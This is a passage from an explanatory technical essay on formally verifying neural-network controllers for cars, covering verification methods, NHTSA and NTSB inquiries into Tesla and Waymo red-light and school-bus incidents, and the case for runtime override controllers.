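Cai, Fan and Bak (2025), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, applied the idea to a case much closer to the braking rule. A car approaches a stopped vehicle, and a network sets the braking force from the camera image 20 times a second. The car must stop before the gap reaches zero. The generator produces each image from the distance and four latent variables that cover everything else in the scene. Its images have 24 times as many values as the runway images.

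The researchers considered distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s, and divided this range into 100 × 100 cells. They first ran 5,000 simulations from each cell. At least one simulation ended in a crash for 3,463 of the 10,000 cells. In many of these cells, such as those a few metres from the stopped vehicle at 30 m/s, no controller could have prevented a crash. The remaining 6,537 cells might be safe, and the next step was to find out how many could be proved safe.

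The runway method proved no case safe, not even that of a car almost stationary 60 metres away. Its cells are 0.6 metres long, while a car travelling at 0.3 m/s or less moves at most 1.5 centimetres between two decisions. But if the car can cross into the next cell, the calculation has to include every position in that cell, including those from which the car could cross into the following one. In the calculation, the car can therefore advance a whole cell at each step until it reaches the obstacle.

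Cai and colleagues reduced this error by joining several rounds of the loop into one network, with a copy of the generator, the controller and the equations of motion for each round. They bounded the network's output with α,β-CROWN and rounded to cells only at the end. They tested this on a convolutional controller and a more modern transformer, which decided 10 times a second.

| Rounds joined together | Cells proved safe, convolutional network | Cells proved safe, transformer |
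|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 390 |
| 2 | 384 | 2,890 |
| 3 | 2,669 | 5,707 |

With three rounds, 38.7% of all cells remained undecided for the convolutional network and 7.8% for the transformer. Much of this difference arises because the transformer decides less often, so the car moves further between decisions and the rounding matters less. When the convolutional network also decided only 10 times a second, its undecided share fell to 7.4%, and at 5 times a second it fell to 3.5%. The slower controllers braked slightly worse, crashing in a few more cells, but were much easier to verify.

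Unlike the single-image checks, these proofs cover complete stops. How well they apply to a real road depends on the generator, and Cai and colleagues state that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world. The proof also limits each latent variable to between −0.01 and 0.01, compared with −0.8 to 0.8 for the runway. The two scales may not be comparable, but if this generator was trained on a similarly wide range, the proof covers only a small fraction of the scenes it can generate. The researchers list wider ranges, more latent variables and sharper images among the extensions that still need faster methods.

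### Images calculated from a known scene

A generator only imitates the camera, whereas in a computer-generated world the images follow exactly from the geometry. *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, 2024) uses scenes made of coloured triangles, as in computer games, and a simple camera model that determines which triangle each pixel shows.

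Their program takes a small region of possible camera positions and computes an "interval image", which has a lowest and a highest red, green and blue value for every pixel. This is a box of images like those around the dashcam photographs, except that the ranges come from the geometry. A pixel in the middle of a plain wall keeps the same colour wherever the camera is in the region, while a pixel at the edge of a roof may show roof or sky, so it gets a wide range.

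α,β-CROWN then finds which directions (left, straight or right) the steering network could choose for any image in the box. Each direction leads to a new region, and the program checks whether the vehicle could touch a triangle on the way there. If so, the collision may be real or may come from ranges that are too wide. The program traces the collision back to the camera positions it would have to come from, splits them into smaller regions and repeats the calculation on those. If this still doesn't settle the matter, it falls back on a slow, exact method that finds all the positions from which the camera records precisely the same image. Habeeb and colleagues prove that the whole procedure is sound and complete for a given scene.

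They tested it on a drone that follows a road and a warehouse robot that follows a yellow line, both with images of 49 × 49 pixels. The program proved all these cases safe:

| Scene | Edges in the scene | Distance covered | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple test scene | 36 | 10.5 m | 3 minutes |
| Buildings | 5,187 | 6.5 m | 48 minutes |
| Warehouse | 50,376 | 10.5 m | 36 hours |
| London streets | 68,400 | 10.5 m | 82 hours |

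An earlier exact method finished only on the simple scene. For the buildings, the vehicle's starting positions filled a cube only one centimetre wide. In five runs with a target 25.5 metres away, a distance a car at 20 m/s covers in about 1.3 seconds, the new program gave no answer within 20 hours.

The guarantee holds for one scene, with its exact shapes and colours. The vehicle always faces the same way and nothing in the scene may move, so the method cannot yet handle a moving car in front, though a developer could include a stopped one. Habeeb and colleagues argue that such proofs are still useful because, in earlier experiments, most crashes found in simulation also happened on a real track, and most drives that were safe in simulation were safe there too. These results are encouraging, but agreement in most cases is much weaker than the proof's guarantee within the scene.

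### A statistical limit on the error

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, do not model images at all. They treat the camera and its network as a measuring device that is sometimes wrong:

y = g(x) + v,

where x is the true state, g(x) is the quantity the network should report, such as the gap, y is what it does report, and v is the error. If v has a known limit, steps 2 and 3 of the loop become simple. The possible reports are the true value plus or minus that limit, and the known controller turns them into possible actions.

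A method called conformal prediction calculates the limit from recorded drives. It sorts N recorded errors from smallest to largest and uses the error at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit, where α is a small probability chosen in advance. With 99 recorded errors and α = 0.05, the limit is the 95th smallest error. The next error has at least a 95% probability of being at or below this limit, whatever the distribution of errors. The only condition is that the new error and the recorded ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

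A drive contains many errors, and each must stay within its limit. The simple remedy is to divide α among the time steps. If α is 5% and there are 100 steps, each step gets 0.05%. That requires at least 1,999 recorded drives, and with exactly that many, the limit at each step is the largest error recorded at that step. Limits this wide make the set of reachable states grow until the proof fails.

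Geng and colleagues get tighter limits by using the fact that errors depend on the state of the vehicle. Images may be more blurred at high speed, for example. Their program divides the states into regions, gives each region its own limit, and searches for the division that loses the least precision in the reachability calculation. For a car, the limit might be 1 metre when the gap is short and 5 metres when it is long. A single limit would have to be 5 metres everywhere, including at short range, where a loose limit does the most harm. However, a set of states can straddle several regions, and the calculation then splits into branches. The program merges branches that overlap, which loses some precision but keeps their number manageable.

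The method was tested on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, with a network that reads the state from images. It was also tested on a one-tenth-scale racing car that measures its surroundings with lasers. In both cases, the sets of reachable states were considerably smaller than with limits that depend on time.

If developers record the drives on real roads, this approach uses data from the actual camera, unlike the other two. But its guarantee is only probabilistic, and it assumes that future drives resemble the recorded ones. Driving in snow would violate this assumption if all the recordings were from summer. A new controller takes the vehicle through different states, so it may also need new recordings. The method needs at least 1/α − 1 recorded drives even for a single error, so a failure probability of one in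 a million would take about a million drives.

### When the controller receives the distance directly

Proofs become much stronger if the network gets the gap and the speed as numbers, perhaps from radar. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) prove that such networks can be safe for an unlimited time. They use differential dynamic logic, which is a logic for systems where a computer makes decisions at certain moments and physical motion continues in between.

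A deliberately simple example by Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, shows how the method works. A car is at position p and must keep p above 0. At least every T seconds, its controller picks a velocity v, which takes effect at once. The claim is

(T > 0 and p > 0) → [(control; motion)*] p > 0.

The square brackets mean "after every possible run of", and the star means "repeated any number of times". The control part allows any velocity for which p + T·v > 0. If p is 4 metres and T is half a second, any velocity above −8 m/s is allowed. This set of permitted actions is called a control envelope.

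The proof only has to cover one round of the loop. If p is above 0 at the start of a round and the velocity comes from the envelope, p is still above 0 at the end. The next round then starts under the same condition, so p stays above 0 forever. A computer doesn't have to follow the car from step to step, and ranges don't build up along the way.

So far the proof covers only the envelope, and a network may choose actions outside it. A verifier must therefore show that for every p above 0, the network's velocity v satisfies p + T·v > 0. This is an ordinary condition on a network's inputs and outputs, of the kind verifiers have handled throughout. Teuber and colleagues prove in their main theorem that if it holds, the envelope's safety guarantee also applies to the network, again for unlimited time.

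They applied this to adaptive cruise control, where a car approaches another that drives at a constant speed. The network receives the gap and the relative speed and chooses an acceleration. Full braking is always permitted, and any other choice is permitted only if it leaves enough room to brake. One way to check this would be to require the gap to exceed w² / (2B), where w is the closing speed and B is the maximum braking deceleration. If w = 10 m/s and B = 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 metres. Suppose the gap is 50 metres and the car accelerates by 2 m/s² for half a second. The gap falls to 44.75 metres and the distance needed rises to 15.1 metres, so the acceleration is allowed.

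Most verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they can't handle the squared speed. Teuber and colleagues split the question into many linear ones, pass these to an existing verifier, and check any counterexamples against the original condition. For the cruise-control networks, this took between 47 and 300 seconds and produced either a proof or a complete list of the situations in which the network acts outside the envelope. The largest network in any of their tests had 270 ReLUs, which is small for a camera network, but a cruise-control proof covers every permitted gap and speed.

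Prebet and colleagues dropped the assumption of constant speed. In their model of a single motorway lane, the other car may accelerate and brake freely within limits, and the vehicle's own response time and braking power may vary. They proved that the envelope prevents collisions for unlimited time. But when they checked two networks trained in a driving simulator, they found numerous counterexamples. They traced part of the problem to differences between the simulator and the written specification it was supposed to follow. A network can learn to be safe in a simulator whose cars behave slightly differently from those in the proof.

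A monitor can also use the same envelope to check each of a network's actions while the car is driving. It replaces any action outside the envelope, usually with braking. It can instead pick the permitted action that the network gives the highest probability, which interferes less with the network's choice.

### What the camera takes away

All these proofs rest on a statement about every gap and every speed. For a network that maps pixels directly to an action, like the action selector, the statement would have to cover every image that could be taken at each gap and speed. We again can't prove it, because we have no description of those images. The monitor doesn't solve this problem, because it needs the true gap to determine which actions are permitted.

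Part of the proof still holds if the vehicle first estimates the gap and then bases its decision on that estimate. A verifier can show that the controller stays inside the envelope for every true state and every estimate within e metres of it, much as the RSS rule above subtracts e before comparing. If the error never exceeds e, the guarantee still holds indefinitely. All the uncertainty about the camera is then contained in e, which testers can at least try to measure. As it stands, the two-network dashcam system could not use this design because it does not estimate distances.

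If e is only a statistical bound, the proof no longer holds for unlimited time. Suppose the chance of an error larger than e is at most 0.1% in each minute of driving, and the minutes are independent. Over 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, the chance of at least one such error can be as high as 63%. Most of these errors would probably be harmless, for instance because the road ahead was empty, but the proof no longer covers what the car does after one.

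## What part could such a proof play in approving a real vehicle?

Fully and partly self-driving cars have run red lights on public roads. The official records of these incidents help show how useful a proof about single images would be to a regulator, although most do not include the reason the car failed to stop.

### Red lights and the Tesla inquiry

In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, and the driver must watch the road at all times. The opening record, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers about 2.9 million vehicles and lists 58 incidents. Fourteen were crashes, which injured 23 people and killed nobody. Some incidents involved red lights, and others involved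 driving in the wrong lane or direction.

In six of the crashes, a Tesla drove into a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. At least some of the Teslas had first stopped completely. Another 18 complaints and one media report allege that FSD moved off before the light changed, did not stop fully, or showed the driver the wrong signal colour. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

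NHTSA gives no cause for any of these incidents, and the value of a proof depends on the cause. If FSD detected the red light and drove on anyway, it broke the braking rule, and the check by Manginas and colleagues looks for that kind of failure. If it mistook the red light for green, it followed the rule and would have passed the check. A Houston driver's complaint to NHTSA that FSD "is not recognizing traffic signals" (Carrier Management, 2025) points to the second explanation. The cars that stopped and then set off are harder to interpret, because they may have misread the light, followed a signal meant for another lane, or reacted to the traffic around them.

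Testing would have been enough at the Joppa junction. If a car repeatedly fails at the same place, driving it there a few times will probably reveal the problem, but a proof about photographs of other junctions would not.

In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for the missing information, citing 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. For each crash, it requested a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must show how FSD classified the signal, whether that classification was correct, whether it conflicted with map data, and what FSD planned to do next. The answers would distinguish errors in detecting a light from errors in responding to it.

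Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for two of the requests to 23 February. Tesla had told the regulator that a keyword search had left 8,313 records for its staff to read. The inquiry began as a preliminary evaluation, the first step before NHTSA can seek a recall. In October 2026, La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) still listed the red-light cases as under review.

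### Cars that the cameras missed

An older inquiry concerns the other half of the braking rule, which is braking for cars ahead. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. FSD relies entirely on cameras, because Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021. To compensate, Tesla added software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software gave no warning until immediately before the impact, if at all. Tesla's records also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

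Part of the cause of these further crashes is public. The check on the braking rule would not have addressed it, because an image passes the check when both networks miss the hazard. A proof that used a human label, "car in front", could have exposed the failure, but only if the verified images included that kind of glare or dust.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded this inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage after a preliminary evaluation. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the inquiry covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Tesla's own analysis suggests that an improved version of the warning software might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

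Outsiders can check little of this. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, nearly all of the 55 documents on the inquiry's public page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's redaction requests. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, raise the same concern about federal crash records.

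### A car that stopped and then drove on

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to supervise them. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation agency, describes one incident in Austin, Texas, in unusual detail. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car encountered a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The car stopped, as Texas law requires, and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and nobody crashed.

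A proof that the car brakes when it sees this bus would have been correct, because the car did brake. The car failed afterwards, when it acted on a person's wrong answer, and no property of an image network covers that. Investigators have not yet determined the probable cause and are also looking at other incidents in which Waymo cars passed school buses in Austin. A month before this incident, Waymo had notified NHTSA of a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles.

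Two other Waymo incidents involve ordinary traffic lights. In January 2024, a stationary car in San Francisco began to move forward while facing a red light. The car braked for a moped, whose rider also braked, fell and slid to a stop in front of the car without touching it. Waymo's report to the regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, gives no cause. In Dallas in May 2026, a driver's dashcam recorded a Waymo car entering a busy junction on red. The video, published in FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*, can't show what the car's software detected.

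### What approval asks for

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, and told the regulator, NHTSA, that the vehicles met all federal safety standards. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit will examine the data behind that certification, including how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

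Under this system, no US authority has to accept a proof before the car goes on sale. A proof could still matter in an inquiry. The December letter to Tesla asks for every analysis, test and simulation related to the alleged failures, along with the tools and pass criteria, and a proof about red lights would belong in Tesla's answer.

The European Union and many countries outside it use type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles combine driving tests with an audit of the manufacturer's safety documents. The UN's vehicle rules have covered automated lane keeping since 2021, and a broader UN regulation on automated driving was due for adoption in 2026.

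Three voluntary standards describe what the safety documents might contain:

- UL 4600 asks for a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim.
- ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as a working camera that is blinded by the sun.
- ISO/PAS 8800 deals with AI in road vehicles, including its training data and its errors.

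Judging by their general approach, none of these standards and rules requires a formal proof of a neural network, but confirming this would mean checking the wording of each clause. A proof could most clearly count as evidence under UL 4600, because it lets developers choose their methods.

The weight of a proof in the approval decision would depend on which claim it supports. A safety case could divide the main claim, "the car stops at red lights", into five smaller ones: the car detects the light, reads its colour correctly, knows which lane it applies to, decides to brake, and brakes early enough. A proof of the braking rule supports only the fourth. Suppose that in a million encounters with red lights, the car misses or misreads the light 80 times, assigns it to the wrong lane 15 times, and wrongly decides not to brake 5 times. Proving that the car always makes the right braking decision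 would rule out only the last 5 of these 100 failures, leaving 95.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) make the same point in general terms, arguing that a verified property of a network gives practical assurance only when it is connected to the requirements of the whole system. The unsolved problems they list include combining different kinds of evidence and certifying a system over its lifetime.

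ISO 21448 suggests a more useful role for such a proof in examining known hazards. Once a developer knows that fog is a hazard, a proof that covers every strength of simulated fog examines it more thoroughly than a few test drives. But road testing sometimes reveals hazards that nobody has thought of, which the proof can't do.

An assessor would also ask whether the verified changes matter on the road. The dashcam result would be weak on this point, because its largest perturbation radius is probably less than one brightness step.

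### From one image to a production car

Each of the two dashcam networks receives one image of 230,400 numbers. Suppose a production car has eight cameras with a million pixels each. At three colour values per pixel, its networks receive 24 million numbers at a time, about 100 times as many. If they use the last ten frames, they receive 240 million.

Manufacturers mostly don't publish the sizes of their networks, so they can't be compared exactly with verified networks such as VGG-16 (138 million parameters). Zheng and colleagues report that vehicles increasingly use foundation models, which are large, general-purpose networks trained on broad data. They expect such models to be very difficult to verify directly, both because the models are so large and because nobody can fully specify what they should do.

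Using several frames also changes the property to be verified. A network with memory may brake for a red light that a lorry is now hiding, or drive on because the light was green a moment ago. The set X would have to contain short videos instead of images, and someone would have to specify how each video may vary, for example by a random flicker in one frame or by glare that builds up over two seconds.

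Adding sensors can make a car safer, but it makes the proof harder. Waymo's cars carry radar and laser sensors as well as cameras, so the other sensors may still detect a car ahead that the cameras lose in glare. A proof about such a system has to cover all its sensors together, and a limit on changes to pixel values has no obvious equivalent for a radar echo. A proof about the camera network alone might fail on an image that the complete car would handle well.

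### Overriding the network while it drives

A developer can leave the large network unverified and check its decisions as the car drives. Zheng and colleagues recommend the Simplex architecture, in which a learned controller normally drives the car and a simple, verified controller takes over when a monitor detects danger.

For red lights, the override could work like this:

1. Use a map to find the next traffic light for the car's lane and the distance to its stop line.
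2. Treat the light as red unless the car has clearly read it as green.
3. Brake if the distance to the line is about to fall below the distance the car needs to stop.
4. If the car is already standing at the line, keep it there until the light is green.

At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a response time of half a second and braking of 4 m/s², a car needs 7.5 + 15² / 8 = 35.6 metres to stop. With a margin of one metre for error in the estimated distance, the override should act at 36.6 metres. It also needs an exception for a light that changes when the car is already too close to stop. A similar rule can cover the car in front, using the safe-distance formula from the previous section.

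These rules use only a few numbers, so a proof can cover every speed and distance within the stated limits. The fourth rule would have kept a Tesla from setting off on red after a complete stop, if the car had read the light correctly and the rule had priority over the network.

The map provides a safeguard against missed lights that the dashcam system lacks. If the detector finds no light where the map shows one, the override treats the light as red, so a missed light makes the car stop unnecessarily instead of driving into the junction. An unnecessary stop is also risky, because the driver behind may not expect it.

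| Failure | Proof of the braking rule | Proof using human labels | Override with a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector finds the red light, network accelerates | Detects it if both are confident | Detects it near labelled images | Stops the car |
| Detector finds no light | Passes it | Detects it near labelled images | Stops the car |
| Detector reads red as green | Passes it | Detects it near labelled images | Lets the car go |
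| Glare hides the car ahead | Passes it | Detects it if the images include such glare | Needs another sensor |
| Remote assistant gives a wrong answer | Does not apply | Does not apply | Helps only if it outranks the assistant |

The override therefore still depends on perception for the colour of the light, the car's position and the gap ahead. The map can also be out of date, and it won't show temporary lights at roadworks or a school bus. When the map and the cameras disagree, the software has to choose which to rely on, and in its letter NHTSA asks Tesla how FSD does this. Where roadside equipment transmits the light's colour by radio, the override could check the camera's reading against that.

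Rules can also conflict. A police officer may wave cars through a red light, or a car may have to cross a line to avoid an obstacle. Manas and colleagues describe "rulebooks", which rank rules so that a car breaks a less important one when it can't obey them all. Every exception makes the override more complicated and adds to what it must detect. Manas and colleagues also describe an experimental planner that looks up the relevant traffic law and has a language model advise the car, for example to stop for a school bus with flashing lights. This planner would not have helped in Austin if the software had accepted the assistant's answer that there was no such bus.

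### Prove the network or prove the override?

Zheng and colleagues favour proving the parts of the system that are simple enough to specify and check. An override can stay the same when the developer retrains the network, so its proof remains valid, whereas the developer has to repeat a proof about the network after every update. The override's proof also covers whole stops, which a proof about single images does not.

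The main argument for verifying the network is that an override can only act on what the car perceives. In the crashes where FSD never detected the vehicle ahead, a gap rule that relied on the same cameras would have had no gap to measure. Tesla's warning software was a run-time check, and it often failed to detect that the cameras couldn't see. Verifying the perception network can reveal some of its failures before the car is on the road. It could also show that the network rarely needs correcting, which matters because an override that brakes hard every few minutes would be dangerous in traffic.

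Supporters of the override can answer that current proofs do not cover these perception failures either, because nobody has a formula for all the ways glare can hide a car. Zheng and colleagues accept that perception errors carry over into the parts of the system that reason about the scene. They want perception software to report "unknown" when it is uncertain, so that the rest of the system can respond cautiously. That helps with doubtful images, but not when a network gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Supporters of verifying the network can reply that searching for counterexamples in advance would be most useful for finding these confident errors.

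For the failures on record, the override looks like the better option to develop first, especially if it can use a second sensor. It is easier to verify, and it covers both a network that doesn't brake for a red light it has detected and a mapped light that the detector misses.

A proof could then focus on the information the override needs. If the map shows where the light should appear in the image, the car can crop the image around it and pass the crop to a separate network that only identifies the light's colour. A 32 × 32 pixel colour crop has 3,072 numbers, and verifiers have already handled networks with inputs of that size. A developer could try to prove that no permitted change in brightness or blur makes this network classify a red light as green. The developer would still have to measure how often the network misclassifies other lights on the road.
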